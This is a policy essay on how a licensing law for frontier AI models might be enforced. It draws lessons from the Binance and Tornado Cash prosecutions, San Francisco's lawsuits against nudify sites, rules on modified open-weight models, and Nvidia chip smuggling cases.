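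Proving that a firm failed to register is much easier than proving harm. In a money laundering case, prosecutors must connect particular funds to a crime and show what the defendant knew about them. To prove a failure to register, they need evidence that the firm moved money for customers and an official register that does not list it. An AI law could similarly make it an offence to release a model above a compute threshold without a certificate. Prosecutors would then not need an expert to persuade a jury that the model was dangerous.

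An offence like this is hard on people who honestly misread the rule. If testing self-driving cars without a permit had carried five years in prison, Uber's managers could have gone to jail over an arguably unclear definition. In April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors to charge licensing violations involving digital assets only if the defendant knew of the requirement and broke it wilfully, according to Mondaq's *Deputy Attorney General Memorandum Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. Congress had not changed the statute, so a later administration could drop that policy. While it lasts, prosecutors lose much of the advantage the statute gives them.

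### How Binance kept its American customers

Binance launched in 2017 and soon had more customers in the United States than in any other country. According to the IRS's announcement of Binance's guilty plea, *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), this meant the company had to register with FinCEN and run an anti-money-laundering programme, but it did neither. For years customers could open an account with only an email address, and Binance never reported a suspicious transaction to FinCEN.

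In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers and opened a separate US exchange for them. It then worked to keep its biggest American customers on the main exchange. Changpeng Zhao, the founder and chief executive, told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". He and other executives planned to help these "VIP" customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Staff also phoned VIPs and encouraged them to provide information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

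An AI developer could likewise publicly block a country while quietly signing up its best customers there through foreign subsidiaries. A regulator would have to check who was using and paying for the model, because the developer's list of supported countries would be weak evidence of where its customers are.

Binance's software matched buyers with sellers automatically, so it paired Americans with people in countries under US sanctions. Between 2018 and 2022 it caused more than $898 million in trades between US users and users in Iran.

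Binance pleaded guilty to charges covering its failure to register, lack of money laundering controls and sanctions violations. It agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion, pay a $1.8 billion fine and accept an independent monitor for three years. Zhao resigned and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He served four months in prison, according to FintecDaily's profile *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026). He did not plead guilty to the failure to register, so his sentence is not an example of someone being jailed merely for lacking a licence.

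### Why an offshore exchange settled

Binance had a good deal to lose in the United States, unlike Clearview, which could ignore European fines because it had nothing to lose in Europe. Prosecutors based their jurisdiction on servers and storage Binance used in the Seattle area and on traders there who had unknowingly dealt with people in sanctioned countries, according to GeekWire's *Binance CEO pleads guilty in Seattle*. The American VIPs also mattered to Binance's other customers, because an exchange is useful only if traders can quickly find someone to trade with, and the VIPs supplied a large share of the trading.

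The settlement also let Binance survive. *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines*, a Bloomberg report in American Banker, described the deal as designed to keep the company operating. If Binance had fought the charges, its banks and trading partners might have left it long before a trial.

Binance's plea also meant that no court had to decide how far section 1960 applies to money transmitters outside the United States. The law journal article *One-hour Money Laundering* lists this among the open legal questions.

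Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users' trades between August 2017 and October 2022. By Becker's inequality, a $4.3 billion penalty deters a company from pursuing that profit if the company believes its chance of being punished is above about 37%.

But the profit leaves out the value of becoming the market leader. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said that Binance had become the largest exchange partly because of its crimes, and PBS News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (2026) still called it the largest almost three years after the plea. FintecDaily puts Zhao's fortune at $114 billion. If the illegal growth accounts for a twentieth of that, it was worth $5.7 billion to him, more than the company's penalty. An AI developer that skips certification to launch before its rivals could gain a similar lead, so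 a fine based only on its profits during the violation might be too small.

### The founder's pardon

President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, after Zhao had served his sentence. The pardon did not refund Binance's penalty. Zhao had kept his majority stake in the company.

*Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) found that more than half of the 88 individual pardons in Trump's first year back in office were for white-collar offences. The White House says lawyers review every request and that Trump wants to help people the Biden administration prosecuted too harshly. Critics saw Zhao's pardon as an exchange of favours, because Binance had business ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company Trump founded with his sons.

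The pardon matters most for its effect on what other executives expect. Prison deters them much less if they think a president will pardon them before they serve the time. Zhao served his four months, so his case is weak evidence that an executive could avoid prison altogether. It is better evidence that a founder can be convicted without losing his company or his influence.

A president can pardon only federal offences, so a state certification law with its own criminal penalties would give some protection against pardons. The FRONTIER Act would remove that option for catastrophic risk by stopping states from requiring certification before release.

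The evidence on how much the plea changed Binance is mixed. *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to company records, Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive. But Binance eventually referred its findings to the Justice Department, which is more than it used to do.

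### Software that its authors cannot change

A blockchain is a public record of transactions kept by many independent computers. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that run automatically when a user sends them money or an instruction. The developers who write a smart contract can keep the power to change it or give it up permanently.

Tornado Cash's developers uploaded their software to the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who learns which account belongs to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash prevents this by pooling deposits from many users and letting each of them withdraw the same amount to a different account. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their control over the pools through a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

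Some people had good reasons to use Tornado Cash. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without making himself a target for Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and North Korea uses such money to fund its weapons programmes.

### Sanctions on code

The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022 and replaced the listing that November. The new listing prohibited dealings with 53 Ethereum addresses. Its main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

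Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury and lost in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership normally includes the right to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them.

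The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court held that a contract needs at least two parties, and that people using a program that ran by itself had no counterparty. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in money. Willett answered that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. He also rejected the services argument, because the code was a tool that people used and itself involved no human effort.

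The ruling left open whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. Its reasoning also would not protect services whose operators keep some control, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out.

The court accepted that its decision had "real-world downsides" and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 statute. A new statute could make using the pools illegal but could not shut them down. They had kept running throughout the sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

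The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the department cited the new legal and policy questions such sanctions raise. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

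### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The ruling left the Justice Department largely free to prosecute the people behind such software, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*. Storm was easy to arrest because he was an American citizen living in Washington State. Officers had arrested him in August 2023 on charges of conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

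Storm argued that he had only written code, that users always controlled their own money and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for transmitting it, according to DLA Piper (2024). Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024) reports that she read section 1960 as requiring a role in transferring funds, but not control over them. She also held that the First Amendment does not protect what code does when it runs.

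In May 2025, a month after Blanche's memo, prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register. It had also emerged that FinCEN doubted whether a similar service was a money transmitter, because that service never held its users' funds. Prosecutors kept the claim that Storm had knowingly helped to transmit criminal money, which required them to prove what he knew. His trial therefore did not test the version of the crime that is easiest to prove.

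On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the section 1960 licensing charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* says that Storm knew more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds had passed through Tornado Cash. He and his co-founders had made over $12 million. The jury deadlocked on the other charges, money laundering and sanctions, which left prosecutors free to retry him, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025).

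Later that month a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime", as The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'* reported. The department would not bring even a charge like Storm's if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users and gave no third party custody and control of users' assets, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025). A future developer in Storm's position could cite that statement to argue against prosecution, at least under the present administration.

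### Should authors answer for what users do?

The strongest part of the case against Storm concerned what he did after publishing the code. Prosecutors said that he and his partners promoted Tornado Cash and paid for the infrastructure it needed, and that Storm continued after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for one large theft. The developers also ran a website that made the pools easier to use. A lawyer quoted in *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control* understood the government's view to be that the founders could have added checks against money laundering but chose not to. Checks on the website would not have stopped skilled hackers from using the pools directly, but they might have stopped others.

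If giving up control were a complete defence, the law would also reward developers for doing it. Those who expected trouble would give up control as early as possible, and later harm would then be impossible to stop.

However, an author can't choose who uses a published program, and useful tools nearly always have some criminal users. Once the pools' code could no longer be changed, Storm had no more power than the Treasury to block a North Korean withdrawal. Coin Center's *To End Regulation by Prosecution, Drop These Three Cases* argues that people should be free to build and publish software without fear of such charges. Someone who writes a privacy tool for dissidents might not release it if they could go to prison for a stranger's crime.

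Both sides have a point, but about different stages. An author has full control until publication and may have none afterwards, so it is fairer to regulate the decision to publish than to punish the author for failing to stop users later. A certification rule would regulate that decision, but it would raise the free speech objection more sharply than Storm's case did, because it would restrict publication itself. Failla's view of code is also only that of one trial judge.

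People who run a service themselves have a much weaker argument. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court considered whether Washington was the right place for the trial and whether the forensic evidence tied him to the service.

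### Hosted models and Binance

A developer that runs a model on its own servers resembles Binance because it has customer accounts, can refuse users, and can shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Making it a crime to operate without a certificate would work well for such a company, because the company could always comply by switching off the model.

The comparison with Binance is weaker for a foreign developer that can do without American customers. Binance needed Americans so that its other users had someone to trade with. An AI model works just as well for a user in Brazil if nobody in the United States has access, so a developer that leaves the American market loses only its American revenue.

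The Binance case also took too long to be a good model for AI safety. American authorities secured the guilty plea six years after the exchange opened. A monitor could still help by improving Binance's controls, because money laundering is ongoing. But if an uncertified model helps someone cause a catastrophe in its first month, a guilty plea six years later would come too late to prevent it. Either the threat of prosecution would have to deter the developer from releasing the model, or officials would also need an emergency order.

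### Published weights and Tornado Cash

Open weights resemble the Tornado Cash pools in that their developers cannot recall them. But the pools run on Ethereum's network without anybody's help, whereas a model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto hardware that can run them. A court could order a website to delete its copy of a model or a cloud company to stop running it, but it could not remove the pools from Ethereum in that way.

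*Van Loon* might not protect weights from sanctions. A developer controls its weights before publication, and a published model often comes with a licence, which suggests that somebody still claims rights in it. But nobody can stop people from using copies they already have, and a similar inability to exclude users persuaded the Fifth Circuit. Even if the Treasury won on this point, it would still face the Act's exemption for informational materials.

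Scaring off lawful users would also be less effective against an AI model than against Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash hides a payment only if many people use the same pool at about the same time, so sanctions that drive away lawful users make it less useful to criminals, even though the code keeps running. A downloaded model works just as well no matter how many other people use it.

It is unclear whether Storm's conviction sets a precedent for developers of open models, because he did much more than publish code. Prosecutors could point to a website, continuing profits and years in which he knew about the criminal money. A developer who releases a model for free and has no further involvement leaves no such evidence, so prosecutors may have nothing to charge unless the law makes the uncertified release itself a crime.

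## Anonymous operators and downloadable models

The people most likely to misuse an AI model are also the least likely to apply for a licence. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised this objection to AI licensing in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a malicious actor can ignore the requirement and train a model anyway, so a licence binds only people who already obey the law.

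A government could make data centres report any customer who uses a great deal of computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan expected falling training costs to defeat such a rule. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, took 60 days on 384 Nvidia chips, and they estimated the cost at less than $1 million. At the cloud rates they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, it would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and a small company could afford even the higher figure.

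They thought that licensing only the most powerful models, those above a compute threshold, might be more practical but would at most "buy a few years of time". They also warned that licensing would leave the industry to a handful of companies. Thousands of apps would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws.

### How much time a threshold buys

Supporters of licensing reply that few organisations can train the most capable models. Falcon was cheap, but it was well behind GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it sensible to start with the companies that train the original models, because they are generally well resourced and can take effective precautions.

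That is a good answer about training, but a malicious actor doesn't have to train a model if someone else publishes one that is good enough, so the value of a threshold depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China reject, at least for cybersecurity, the assumption that these models are safely six months behind.

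Their main example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release about five months earlier. So the lag in the chairmen's own example was not much shorter than the six months they dispute.

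The American developer competes with Zhipu, so it may have had reason to stress the threat. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but that compares it only with other open models. Still, even a lag twice as long would be under a year. For hacking, at least, Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" now looks optimistic.

A five-month delay can be useful because software companies could use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar one. The same delay would probably help much less with a model that could assist in making a biological weapon, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to send out.

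Zhipu is also not one of the rogue actors that Kapoor and Narayanan described, because it has a name and an address and released its model openly. The people who download the model are anonymous.

The other reply to the objection is that rules can bind the companies that host and sell AI services. Many people who misuse AI don't run a model themselves but use a website or app, whose operator needs a web host, a way to take payments and a way to find customers. The campaign against "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes, shows how well pressure on such companies can work.

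### San Francisco's lawsuit

Nudify services spread in 2023, when general-purpose image models made it possible to target any woman with a single photo, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Punishing the users does not remove the service. Fortune (2024) reported that a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, but that the tool was still online afterwards.

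In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited nudify sites. Some of the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Together the 16 had received more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law.

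A victim would have struggled to bring such a case. The images carry no mark linking them to a particular site, as Chiu's deputy pointed out, so a victim usually can't tell whom to sue. The city did not have to trace individual images because it sued over what the sites offered to the public.

Chiu's office had to find the owners, several of whom had hidden their identities. Chiu told ABC7 News, in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, that his office had tracked the first ten sites partly by contacting the search and payment companies they used. In March 2025 the office filed an amended complaint naming owners it had previously been unable to identify.

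Two months later, Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, became the first to settle, agreeing to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. By then ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Some domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and manage web addresses, helped take sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

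*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) contains an interview with Chiu about the state of the lawsuit 18 months after it began. The city had served papers on eight defendants, and two of them had settled. It expected to win by default against at least three companies and was still trying to serve one man. Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California".

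A court gives the plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant never responds. Such a judgment is easy to win, but the money is hard to collect from a foreign company with no American assets. An order to shut down a website can still work if a registrar that obeys American courts controls the site's domain name. This gives San Francisco an advantage over the European regulators who fined Clearview, because only Clearview could pay those fines.

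The lawsuit closed most of the sites it first targeted, but the market did not shrink. Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had nearly two million, over twice its monthly average for the preceding winter and spring. Customers of the closed sites may have moved to others. Total traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but fake nudes were still easy to get in late 2025.

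### The companies that nudify services depend on

A few large companies supply much of what nudifier sites need. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62. Google let users of 53 of the sites sign in with their Google accounts.

Losing a supplier can close a site at once. MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a "critical service provider" withdrew permanently. The provider's identity is unknown, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Its operators also blamed a loss of data, which may have mattered just as much, because an operator with a backup can look for another provider.

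MrDeepFakes had grown after Reddit removed an earlier deepfake forum, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The paper also notes that earlier research found that cutting off harmful sites' payments or advertising had only a limited deterrent effect. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recommends stricter rules for payment processors, file-sharing services and the platforms that host models. It also recommends more consistent moderation, since users otherwise move to whichever platform enforces its rules least.

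Meta has both acted against nudify services and run their ads. In June 2025 it sued the developer of Crush AI, a nudify service whose ads had appeared on Facebook and Instagram more than 8,000 times in two weeks. Meta still ran at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools from September to late that year, by Indicator's count. The lawsuit targeted only one advertiser, although Meta's checks were weak for all of them. A penalty for each ad would have given Meta a stronger reason to improve those checks.

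Chiu made that kind of threat against Apple and Google in July 2026, demanding that they remove 13 apps, stop processing payments for the developers and regularly check for replacements. California law forbids supporting services that make deepfake pornography, and he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" its sale by taking a share of the apps' revenue. They had 28 days to respond and faced penalties of at least $25,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*.

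Google removed all five of the nudify apps on its store. Apple removed three of its eight and began closing their developers' accounts, its spokesman said in ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*. It told other developers to fix their apps or have them removed. Both companies had kept DeepSeek's app in their German stores for months after Berlin's data protection commissioner reported it. In San Francisco, a law applied to them directly, and the nudify apps already broke the companies' own rules.

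But removing apps one at a time has the same drawback as closing sites one at a time. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swapping apps in the two stores and tested 155. About 70% of those tested would put a face onto a nude image, and none openly advertised this. In October Apple explicitly banned apps that hide such features. Sherman, who campaigns for tougher enforcement, wrote in December that the stores still hosted more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes (*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, 2026).

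Under a certification law, an app store could ask developers which certified model each app runs and remove apps whose developers don't name one, but it would need a way to check the answers.

### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, regulates intimate images, not the tools used to make them. It makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This requirement also covers copies of the image, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026).

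Because the duty falls on the platform, it works even if nobody learns who made the image. The FTC enforces it. On 20 May it announced warning letters to a dozen websites, and in September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms that miss the deadline. The agency therefore relies partly on victims to detect violations. Victims have a strong reason to report violations, but they can do so only if they know the image exists.

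Two days is also long enough for classmates to save a picture and share it privately. A similar duty could require model hosts to take down an uncertified model within 48 hours of an official notice. This would limit how many people downloaded the model, but those who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

Minnesota has gone further by banning nudify tools themselves, which is closer to a rule against releasing an uncertified model. Elon Musk's company challenged the law on free speech grounds. In September 2026 a judge ruled against the company, reasoning that its delay of almost three months before suing undercut its claim of irreparable harm. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for Musk on this subject, argues that the law is badly drafted because it covers pictures of the inner thigh and applies even if the person in the picture consented. A ban on a tool also blocks any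 lawful uses it has, so it needs a more careful definition than a duty to remove an image.

### People who modify a published model

According to San Francisco's complaint, nudify services use open-source image models that the services' operators trained further on pornography. A certificate for the original model would be little evidence that these altered versions are safe. Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies another organisation's model a "downstream developer" and the organisation that trained the original an "upstream developer".

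There are many downstream developers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by the time of the article, many of them apparently modified copies. Most people who make such copies do useful work, such as adapting a general model for hospitals, and some improve safety.

A modification can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, or by making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research that measured these capability gains by how much extra training computation a developer would have needed to get the same result. Most of the techniques studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

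Improving a model after it has been trained weakens compute thresholds. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and someone else then improves it by as much as a twentyfold increase in training computation would. On the benchmarks that improve, it would perform like a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, though it has used hardly any more computation. It would not be that much better at everything.

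Williams and colleagues compare three responses.

| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Make some of them register and test the altered model | A regulator can act directly against whoever raised the risk | Thousands of small firms and individuals to supervise |
| Regulate upstream developers | Require them to plan for likely modifications and monitor customers | Fewer, richer companies to supervise | Impractical in many respects once the weights are public |
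| Add no new rules | Clarify negligence law and publish voluntary guidance | No new burden on harmless developers | Victims struggle to prove fault, and guidance is easy to ignore |

They recommend issuing guidance now and, if a government regulates modified models at all, placing duties on upstream developers. They recommend that governments watch for harm from these models before deciding whether to regulate downstream developers too. Their caution has some basis, because they found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had caused harm. But that may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification, as San Francisco's experience with unmarked images suggests.

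The upstream option also has a loophole, as they acknowledge. If only the original developer has duties, it can set up a subsidiary to make the modifications it is not allowed to make.

### The EU's one-third test

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model already counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out how much computation that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

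If the original model was trained with 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10^24 to be covered. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original computation uses 10^23 operations, about 1/33 of that threshold. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered.

The test helps a hospital or a start-up be fairly sure that it has not become a provider, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous modifications. The House chairmen say that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. That would be far less than a third of what Zhipu used to train it, so the person would not become a provider under the test, however dangerous the modified model was.

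Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that depends more on what the modifier knew. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A modifier who knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards would have to register and show that the altered model was still safe enough. The same duties would apply if there was another reason to believe the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer.

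A criminal would not register, so Kapoor and Narayanan's objection applies here too. But the rule would give prosecutors an offence that is easier to prove than harm, much like the offence of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It would also give model hosts a reason to remove unregistered altered models. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts for further research, although it may matter more than any duty on modifiers when those modifiers are anonymous.

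### Rules for buyers and users

Nobody can recall published weights, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not switch off their code. Every copy already downloaded will keep working.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, points out that a foreign developer that gives away its model weights earns nothing from European downloads, so the threat of losing the European market has little force. He places DeepSeek among the developers entirely beyond the EU's reach, but that is too strong, since DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in 2025, months after Italy banned its chatbot.

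He also thinks that regulators lack the means to check what open-source developers declare. This is true of claims about training data, since developers disclosed even basic information about it for only 12% of the Chinese open models he discusses. Regulators can check safety claims more easily, because they can download the weights and test them without asking the developer. This makes published models easier to inspect than hosted ones, although they are much harder to withdraw.

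Governments can instead restrict who may use an uncertified model. The House chairmen's investigation found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The companies like the models' low price and the freedom to adapt them. They used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models as an alternative.

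Unlike Zhipu, these users are easy for American officials to reach. A contractor that uses a forbidden model can lose its contract. A bank supervisor could require banks to use only certified models, and banks would probably comply to keep their licences.

The chairmen argue for acting early because removal becomes expensive. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment in American telephone networks, years after a House committee first warned about it. AI models could be harder to find than radio equipment, because someone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. A company might therefore break a ban without knowing it. The chairmen's recommendations include a section on finding out which models are running, and a ban would be unfair without some way to do that. The rules could require suppliers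 to tell customers which model a product is built on, with penalties for lying.

Such limits make most sense when a model endangers its user, for instance through a hidden flaw that leaks a bank's records. They do much less to prevent deliberate misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek inside the banks would not have stopped that attack, because the attacker was the one using it.

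## Chips and computing power as the point of control

The attacker who broke into South Korea's banks used a model that anyone can download, but someone still had to supply the hardware to run it. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware. Governments can't recall published weights, so they have tried to control chips, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Export law suits physical goods such as chips much better than the hosted models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026. But smugglers have moved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of capability.

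### Why chips attract enforcers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large clusters of chips, count the chips and deny them to particular buyers. The chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, a single Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of those, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

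Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills, would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days. This estimate assumes that an H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that during training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost almost $1 billion. With their cooling and other equipment, they would use about as much electricity as a small city.

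A smuggler can't copy chips like files, so getting twice the computing power means moving twice the hardware. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. One server with eight recent Nvidia chips can run DeepSeek-R1, so chip controls mainly affect who can train a frontier model or serve it to millions of people.

### The smuggling prosecutions

According to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026), four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026 involve about $974 million in restricted chips and servers. Prosecutors charged eleven people, two of whom had pleaded guilty by the end of November.

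| Where | Made public | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | November 2025 | 400 older Nvidia chips reached China, and the defendants tried to send newer ones |
| Texas | December 2025 | A smuggling network exported or tried to export at least $160 million in chips |
| New York | March 2026 | Former officials of a server maker conspired to divert its products |
| California | October 2026 | A company owner helped smuggle over $300 million in servers |

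The New York case is the largest. Its first defendants included Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, formerly of the American server maker Super Micro. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes as a Chinese electronics executive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the three men conspired to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is based in Singapore and that the new charges involve more than 1,000 servers. No jury has yet considered these allegations.

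Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, puts the New York case alone at $2.5 billion, far more than Faisal's total for all four cases. The March indictment described about $2.5 billion in sales to one Southeast Asian buyer, but said that at least $510 million worth of servers had gone to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. Faisal's total appears to include only the smaller sum, which would explain the difference.

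The California defendant faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Law360 also reports his arrest, in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. A sentence that long is a serious threat to someone living in California, but American police can't arrest a buyer in Shenzhen.

Faisal writes that in each of the four cases, the buyers obtained the hardware legally from American suppliers and the diversion happened further down the supply chain. A licence officer who checked only the first sale would have seen nothing wrong. Someone has to keep checking the hardware after delivery, just as a certifier has to keep checking a model after release.

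American policy has also shifted during the prosecutions. On the day officials announced the Texas case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, one of the chips in that case. Legal sales make smuggling less profitable, but they do so by relaxing part of the export controls.

### How many chips got through

In the best-known estimate, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The range is wide because they had to infer the number from press reports, sellers' claims and other indirect evidence.

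The prosecutions allow a rough check on the estimates. At $30,000 a chip, $974 million would buy about 32,000 chips, and probably fewer, since servers contain other expensive parts. That is less than a quarter of the median estimate for 2024, although many of the shipments in these cases took place in 2025. If the median is about right, most smuggled chips have not led to a public case. A true figure near 10,000 would mean that a much larger share had, but such a low figure looks unlikely because prosecutors allege in one case alone that half a billion dollars of servers reached China within weeks.

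BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has few people to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers visit foreign buyers to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. A single visit can be a large job. One inspection in the recent cases involved 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). BIS's 2025 budget for all the technologies it controls was about $191 million, not much more than the value of the chips in the Texas case.

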